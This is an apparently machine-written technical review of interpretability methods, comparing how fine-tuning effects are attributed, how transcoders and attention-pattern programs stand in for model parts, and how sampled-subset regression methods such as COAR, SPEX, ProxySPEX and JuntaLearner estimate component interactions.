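The split counts an unchanged layer's response to a changed input as pre-training, even when fine-tuning caused the change. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. The first layer adds 0 before fine-tuning and 1 after it, and the second layer adds the square of its input in both models. The pre-trained model's final state is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the fine-tuned model's is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The fine-tuning total is 1 and the pre-training total is 4, so TuCo is 0.2. Fine-tuning caused the whole difference of 4 between the final states, but TuCo counts 3 units of it as pre-training because they came from the second layer.

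In terms of the bank example, TuCo measures the changed function on the new input. Each layer's fine-tuning component therefore includes the interaction, while the effect of the changed input is counted in the pre-training component. Because neither version of a layer runs on the base model's state, TuCo cannot show whether a change is portable, like OpenMath2's, or depends on earlier changes.

Nuti and colleagues prove that the components limit how far apart the two models' final states can be. At each depth, take the fine-tuning component's share of the accumulated output, computed in the same way as TuCo but over all tokens, and let β be the largest share. For a model with L layers,

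distance ≤ L × M × (1 + K)^L × β / (1 − β)

Here M is the largest output a pre-trained layer can have, and K limits how fast that output changes with the layer's input. If β is 0, the final states are identical. The bound is too loose to be a useful estimate, since with K = 1 and L = 32 layers the factor (1 + K)^L is about 4 billion.

TuCo uses the totals at the last layer instead of the largest share at any depth. If fine-tuning adds a vector at one layer and removes it at a later one, the two contributions cancel and TuCo includes neither.

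The experiments support the split better than the bound does. Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor α at every layer, so that α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 would restore the pre-trained layers. Raising α by 25% increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best α between 0.75 and 1.25 for each task in a general knowledge benchmark improved accuracy significantly on 71% of tasks, by 1.0 to 2.7% on average depending on the model. Fine-tuning had evidently not given the component the best size for every task.

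TuCo was also higher for chat prompts than for ordinary web text, as expected if it measures the effect of training on chats. It separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.89 or higher in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth. It was generally lower on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

A direct comparison of the final states can give a different result. In the example above, the corresponding final-state score is 4 / (2 + 4), or 0.67, instead of 0.2. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. The final-state score fell at first while TuCo rose. They suggest that the fine-tuned parts became more active even after the next token had stopped changing.

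### A sparse stand-in for the difference

TuCo measures the size of the fine-tuning component but does not show what that component does. Hu and colleagues approximate the MLP part of the component with transcoders, small networks that compute their output from features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each layer, they keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder beside it, called an adapter, to supply the difference between the outputs of the base and fine-tuned MLPs.

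With an average of only 0.1 active features per layer and token, the adapters cut the rate at which the top tokens differed from 28.5% to 13.6%. With 10 active features, the rate was 9.2%. Retraining the MLPs themselves on the same kind of data gave 8.5%, so the sparse form loses little. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the reasoning model's gain in accuracy.

The model has 28 layers, so original layers and layers with adapters can be combined in 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways. Hu and colleagues trained on hybrids that switch once between the two kinds, some starting with original layers and others with adapter layers. Without this part of the training, the internal states still matched closely, but replacing only some of the layers changed the output much more. A close match between states therefore doesn't guarantee that the layers are interchangeable.

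Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the adapters' features. Removing these features shortened the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers but slightly reduced its accuracy. This second test matters because editing a stand-in provides evidence about the original only if the original responds in the same way.

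### Programs in place of attention patterns

A written program is easier to understand than a transcoder because a person can read it. Hayes and colleagues searched for programs that reproduce the attention patterns of every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded each head's patterns on short children's stories and kept the largest 2.5% of the weights. They gave a summary of these weights to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to write a Python function that produces the pattern from the text. They then gave it one round of feedback on the function's best and worst cases, and kept whichever version did better on new text. The 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150 in total.

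A program's score is its overlap with the head's real attention pattern, which is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Many of these programs attend mostly to the first token.

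Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Replacing 30–40% caused no significant loss on six question-answering benchmarks. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of those heads.

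That conclusion is too strong, because their own control, which set the same heads to zero in the same order, did about as well on the benchmarks until half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been zeroed. Up to those points, the benchmarks cannot distinguish replacing a head with a good program from removing the head. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so a modest loss could go undetected.

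Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and on it the programs did better than zeros at every level in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama they did better only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest this is because many of the heads replaced first are attention sinks, which direct their attention to the first token and contribute little.

Replacing heads with programs of the wrong kind was far worse than deleting them, and raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. A likely reason is spoofing, since a sink head given the wrong pattern copies real content from the wrong tokens, while one set to zero adds nothing.

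Even the successful replacements are partial, because the program supplies only the attention pattern. Replacing heads in order of fit also gives the most favourable of many possible curves, and the curve alone can't show how the programs' errors interact.

### Transcoders with error terms

Transcoders can also replace whole MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

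To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add to each reconstructed MLP output an error term,

error = MLP output − transcoder output

with both outputs computed on the original run. All the activations and logits then match the original exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

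The outputs match however poor the transcoder is, because the error term makes up the difference. Suppose an MLP squares its input and receives 3, so its output is 9. A transcoder that doubles its input returns 6, so the error term is 3. A transcoder that always returns 0 also gives an exact match, with an error term of 9.

The original MLP and its replacement give different outputs when something changes upstream. If an earlier edit lowers the input from 3 to 1, the MLP's output falls from 9 to 1. The doubling transcoder returns 2, but the error term is a fixed value and stays at 3, so their sum is 5. The replacement's output therefore drops by only 4, while the original's drops by 8.

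The subset sum is exact in another sense, because its terms restate the measured drops for all 2ⁿ sets of edited components. A local replacement model reproduces only one unedited run, but it predicts the effects of edits using a proposed mechanism that may be wrong. Neither kind of exactness is evidence for a mechanism, but the replacement model's predictions can be tested.

One way to judge a replacement model is to measure how much it relies on its error terms. Each path of influence traced back from the output ends at either the prompt's tokens or an error term, and the replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the tokens. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for single-layer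 transcoders, with completeness of 0.80 and 0.78 respectively. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reaches about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

A high replacement score is useful only if the features are few and understandable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that keeping all of the model's own MLP neurons gives a score of 1.0, because they leave no error. By contrast, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits whose interpreted part depends on an uninterpreted remainder, and removing the error terms severely disrupts the model.

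Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions by making the same change to a feature in the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Errors in the size of the effects were worse for larger transcoders, even though these reconstruct the MLPs better. The influence of one feature on another in the replacement model still had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The method therefore seems reasonably good at finding which features matter nearby, but much less reliable for predicting the result of an edit many layers later.

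Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model chooses where to attend. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the replacement model attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but cannot explain why the heads attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. These contributions, together with bias and error terms, add up exactly to the score before softmax, because that score is linear in each position's state separately. In the "Sally" example, one important pair has a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions.

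Kamath and colleagues tried replacing the attention layers with transcoders as well, but errors accumulated across layers until the error terms dominated. They instead describe the residual stream at each layer with sparse autoencoders, which loses the linear steps through the MLPs. To test the "Sally" explanation, they stopped selected heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle feature at the earlier "Sally", and the model began to predict common aunts' names instead. They had to edit roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the edited ones.

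## Estimates from sampled subsets of components

Nobody can run all 2ⁿ edited sets of a model with hundreds of components. But a researcher can run a few thousand of them and fit a function that predicts the drops for the rest. The simplest such function gives each component one score and adds the scores of the edited components:

predicted D(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over all components i in S

The researcher draws edited sets at random, measures the drop for each, and uses linear regression to find the constant b and the scores wᵢ that minimise the squared error. A richer function might also have a coefficient for each pair of components.

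The researcher then tests the function on held-out sets, which are edited sets not used in the fit. Passing this test provides evidence that an exact total does not, because the function could have failed. A function with 17 coefficients can match 128 new drops only if the drops follow a simple pattern. However, held-out sets usually come from the same distribution as the sets used for fitting, so the test covers sets typical of that distribution and may miss unusual ones.

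A fitted score also differs from a single effect because it averages a component's effect over the sampled states of the other components. If each component has an independent 50% chance of being edited, the best-fitting scores are the Banzhaf values. For the system max(A, B) + A × C, these equal the Shapley values of 1, ½ and ½, whereas the single effects are 1, 0 and 1. The sum of the edited components' scores differs from the actual drop by ½ for four of the eight possible sets of edits. The mean squared error is 1/8 and the variance of the drops is 1/2, so the scores leave 25% of the variance unexplained.

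### Additive scores for image classifiers

Shah and colleagues applied this approach to large models in 2024 with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). Each run sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero and records the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. After many runs on one image, COAR fits one additive score per component for that image.

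| Model | Components | Share zeroed in each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small image classifier) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 (larger classifier) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

On held-out sets, the average correlation between predicted and measured margins was 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for ResNet-50. Adding up single effects gave a correlation of only 0.34 for ResNet-50, probably because a single effect is measured with the rest of the model intact, while each test run removed more than 1,000 other components.

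A correlation of 0.74 means the scores explain roughly 55% of the variance. Sampling error probably accounts for little of the remaining 45% in ResNet-18, because there were about 22 runs for each coefficient. Most of the unexplained variance is therefore likely to be interaction, which more runs would not remove. When the test sets grew from 10% of the components to 12.5% and 15%, the correlation fell to 0.70 and 0.68. The decline is slow, but it doesn't show how well the scores would predict the effects of edits that remove most of the model.

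Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose edits, which is a harder test because the chosen sets are far from random. Zeroing eight of ResNet-50's components cut its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. In another experiment, they planted a blue square in some of a ResNet-18's training images so that the model learned to answer "airplane" when the square was present. Zeroing 25 components raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Additive scores can evidently identify useful edits even when they leave much of the variance unexplained.

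Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, later extended COAR to include interactions. They replaced its linear function with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which passes each input through learned curves and adds the results, often over several layers. They then approximated the fitted network with a formula and differentiated it with respect to two or more components to get the interactions between them. In preliminary results on image classifiers, the extended version predicted the effects of edits more accurately than the linear one.

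*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that classifies sprays of particles. The method makes small random changes to the particles' measured momenta, so its interactions are between the network's inputs instead of its components.

A derivative of this kind describes curvature at one point, so it equals a pair term only if the curvature is constant. If every training run either keeps a component or removes it completely, the data contain no information about partial removal, so the derivative at those intermediate states depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

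### The share of variance beyond single effects

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how much an additive function misses when the components are sparse autoencoder features. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, remove random subsets of them, and leave the rest of the state unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They run the model with 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets removed, fit a function to 256 of the results, and test it on the other 128.

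Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the mean squared error of the best possible fit with terms up to order r, divided by the variance V of the output. If each feature has an independent 50% chance of being removed, this equals

SAR_r = (1/V) Σ m(T)² / 4^|T|, summed over all sets T with more than r features

where m(T) is the interaction term for T, averaged over all states of the other features. This is functional ANOVA applied to features that are either present or absent. For max(A, B) + A × C, the pair terms +1 and −1 give SAR₁ = (1/16 + 1/16) / (1/2) = 0.25, the same 25% as before.

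Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including IOI and subject-verb agreement, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At one fairly late layer in each model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. Earlier layers were less additive. For factual recall in Llama, SAR₁ was 0.28 at layer 8 and 0.09 at layer 27.

To test whether the features themselves matter, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature vectors with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. Removing all 16 mixtures has the same effect as removing all 16 features, but removing only some of the mixtures does not have the same effect as removing only some of the features. The features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral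 (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for the greater-than task in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). The features may do better because most of them are often inactive normally, so removing one leaves the model in a fairly ordinary state, whereas subtracting a random mixture may not.

The mixtures also became more additive with depth in eight of nine comparisons. Some of the trend therefore comes from having fewer layers left to compute, regardless of the components.

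### What pair terms add

Adding a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs on the held-out subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. Replacing the pair terms with 120 random third-order terms gave worse predictions in every combination, so the number of extra coefficients alone does not explain the improvement.

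However, the pairwise function needs enough runs. With 160 runs for fitting instead of 256, it ranked subsets better than the additive function in only 9 of the 18 combinations. With 137 coefficients, it fits some chance patterns in a small sample, which raises its error on new subsets. Fitting by least squares on m runs multiplies that error by about 1 + 137/(m − 138), according to a standard approximation.

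| Runs used for fitting | Measured residual with pairs | Residual after dividing by this factor |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 0.0042 |

The corrected figures are almost identical, so interactions above order 2 probably account for only about 0.4% of the variance here. More than half of the measured residual at 256 runs seems to be fitting error.

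Interactions were much larger in a test of steering, which adds vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering vectors for Llama-3.1 8B, ran 1,024 combinations, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions from 14 subjects. The additive function left a residual of 0.64 and had a rank fidelity of 0.587. Adding pairwise terms reduced the residual to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity to 0.779. The vectors act at 16 different layers, so the effect of a later vector can depend on earlier ones. Measuring accuracy instead of logits can also create interactions by itself.

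The improvement was uneven across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and fell slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. The residual also rose in law, which suggests that the pair terms added more fitting error than they removed.

### Large terms behind a small residual

SAR is an average over random subsets, so it can be small even if the additive function is badly wrong about a particular set. Suppose there are 16 features, and removing each one lowers the output by 1. These effects add up, but removing all ten features in one particular group lowers the output by a further 10. Removing those ten therefore lowers the output by 20, while the best additive function predicts a drop of about 10.1. SAR₁ is still only 0.023.

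The residual is small because a random subset has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing all ten features. There is a 69% chance that none of 384 random subsets does, in which case neither the fit nor the held-out test shows the interaction.

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ also limits how often the best additive function puts two subsets in the wrong order. When the function reverses a pair, its error on the difference between the two subsets is at least as large as that difference, so frequently reversing pairs that differ greatly would require a large average error. This limit also holds only on average over random pairs.

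This matters because researchers often want to remove specific sets of components, such as a group of heads together with all its backups. The IOI circuit has 11 name mover and backup heads, and a random half of the model's heads would include all of them about once in 2,000 draws. A researcher interested in one set should remove that set directly, which takes one extra run.

### Searching for a few large interactions

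With 100 components there are about 79 million possible interactions of order 5 or less, too many to fit directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of them matter. The paper applies the method to words, sentences and image patches in a model's input, but it works the same way for any removable parts.

SPEX writes the drop as a sum of Fourier coefficients F(T):

D(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all sets T

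where |S∩T| is the number of components that S and T share. Each coefficient therefore enters with a plus or minus sign in every run. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Run families of edited sets built so that groups of coefficients are added together, each group in its own bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Find out which set T that coefficient belongs to. Reverse the state of a component in every run of the family, so that it is removed where it was present and present where it was removed. The coefficient changes sign only if T contains the component. If reversing A or C changes the sign and reversing any other component does not, T is {A, C}.
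3. Subtract the known coefficients from the other bins. This may leave a single large coefficient in bins that had several, so repeat the search.

SPEX reverses groups of components chosen with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged messages. It needs about 5 log n families of runs to identify a set of up to five components, whereas reversing components one at a time would require a family for each of the n components. The total is about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n runs, or roughly 20,000 for 100 components.

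Fourier coefficients are also easier to measure than interaction terms. A coefficient is an average over many runs, so independent errors shrink instead of growing with the order. The researcher can convert the coefficients afterwards with

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(U), summed over all sets U that contain T

but the factor 2^|T| then magnifies any error in them.

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when there are many important interactions. A single interaction term can also make it fail. In the example with 16 features, the ten-way term has a value of 10, but it is spread over 1,024 Fourier coefficients of about 0.01 each, while the coefficient for each feature alone is about 0.5. A search for large coefficients would probably miss the ten-way term.

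Researchers can test the interactions SPEX finds by making new edits. GPT-4o mini answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time, and SPEX found an interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" alone with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the failures.

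### Fewer runs through hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that a large interaction among a set of components usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one component from an important set were also important.

ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to runs in which randomly chosen sets of components are edited. A tree splits the runs by whether one component is present, then splits each group by another component, so a path through the tree represents an interaction. ProxySPEX then calculates the fitted trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, about 200 in two of the tests.

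The hierarchy matters because each split has to reduce the error immediately. In a three-way XOR, no input helps on its own, so no first split reduces the error. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees performed poorly in simulations with five-way interactions and no lower-order effects.

They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking 96 heads from three neighbouring layers at a time. They ran 5,000 random subsets and measured accuracy on 120 history questions, which took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep. At every level of pruning they tested, the resulting models were more accurate on the other 111 questions than models pruned with additive scores, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices. With so few questions, though, small differences could be due to chance.

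In the first three layers, the heads' effects were mostly additive. Interactions mattered more in the last three, especially between heads in the same layer. This may be partly due to how the experiment was done. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining ones in that layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others were missing. Scaling would create interactions within a layer even in a linear model, but it does not explain why interactions increased with depth.

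Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for features, which were usually more additive in later layers. The results may not conflict, because one experiment measured accuracy after removing whole heads and the other mostly measured logits after removing features at one position. Running both kinds of edit with the same output measure would show whether heads and features really differ.

### Pinning components that would compensate

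In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to rank components without distortion from self-repair. They borrow a technique from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw does make a difference.

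In a network, the facts held fixed are the outputs of later components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call witnesses. They pin each witness to its value in the run before the edit, so it cannot compensate for the edit. Without pinning, the backups had an effect of 0.74 on the IOI task, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. After averaging over sets of pinned components, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

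Pinning a component at its original value reveals a backup only if the backup's output changes after an edit. Suppose the output is A + B, where A is 1 and B is 0, but B becomes 1 when A is replaced by 0. Replacing A then has no effect on the output unless B is pinned at 0, in which case the output drops by 1. If the output is instead max(A, B) and B is 1 whether or not A is replaced, pinning B changes nothing, and the backup can be detected only by editing A and B together.

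Pinning can also hide real effects. If the name movers are pinned, for example, removing an S-inhibition head can no longer act through them.

### Learning a ranking from sampled sets

JuntaLearner, the method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, learns which sets to edit instead of sampling them evenly. Each head has an adjustable score, initially 0. At each step the algorithm adds random noise to the scores, selects the k highest-scoring heads to edit, and may pin some of the later heads. It replaces the selected heads' outputs with values from a second prompt and measures the drop. It then adjusts the scores by gradient ascent to make sets with large drops more likely. Choosing the top k has no useful derivative, so the gradient calculation treats the choice as smooth.

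The edited sets shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can include a component together with its backups, and smaller sets help separate the members. The algorithm limits the influence of any single step, then produces the final ranking using the gradients recorded over the whole run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three measures to test the rankings on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Kill is the damage from replacing the highest-ranked heads, as a share of the damage from replacing all heads. Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when all the other heads are replaced. Net is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The table gives averages over many circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits.

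| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Best gradient-based approximation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The first row overstates performance because the settings were chosen using the same scores that the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than single effects on average. Its clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, Llama, which has 1,024 heads. On Llama's slowest task, training it took 14 to 16 minutes, while measuring all the single effects took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than measuring single effects.

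*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also learns a ranking, but it does so by replacing everything outside the circuit, and faithfulness measures the effect of that same replacement. It beat JuntaLearner's standard settings on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but lost on kill in 12 and on net in 13. In the paper's experiments, some strong gradient-based methods did much worse when the reference was zeros instead of values from another prompt, while Matryoshka attribution still did well.

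The two methods were also compared on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task. A single untuned run of JuntaLearner did better than Matryoshka attribution on kill and net. On faithfulness, Matryoshka attribution scored better when the measure rewarded circuits that outperform the whole model, and JuntaLearner scored much better when the measure penalised them.

Pinning contributed little to these results. The standard settings for all three models don't use it, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness. The reductions probably occur because pinning blocks normal effects along with self-repair.

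Shrinking sets did better than single heads on all three measures in all three models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard this benefit as their clearest evidence that sets matter, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because each estimated difference was smaller than its own standard deviation.

### Cost and failure compared

The methods estimate different things, so a single ranking of them would be misleading.

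| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | One additive score per component, averaged over small random edits | 50,000 to 200,000 runs per image | Leaves out interactions |
| SAR with pair terms | The share of variance above a chosen order, with average single and pair effects | 384 runs per prompt for 16 features | Averages away large terms on rare sets |
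| SPEX | The largest Fourier coefficients | About 20,000 runs for 100 components | Needs few large coefficients |
| ProxySPEX | The same coefficients, through decision trees | 5,000 runs for 96 heads | Misses interactions without lower-order effects |
| JuntaLearner | A ranking of components | 30 to 150 training steps, each with many runs | Gives no interaction terms, and pinning can hide real effects |

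Sampling can also be the first stage of an exact analysis. A researcher could use ProxySPEX or JuntaLearner to find ten heads that seem to matter together, then run all 1,024 of their subsets. This would take about half an hour at the Llama experiment's speed of about 1.7 seconds per run. The second stage would give every interaction term among the ten heads, including a ten-way term that random sampling would almost certainly miss. However, it could not detect a backup that the first stage had left out.
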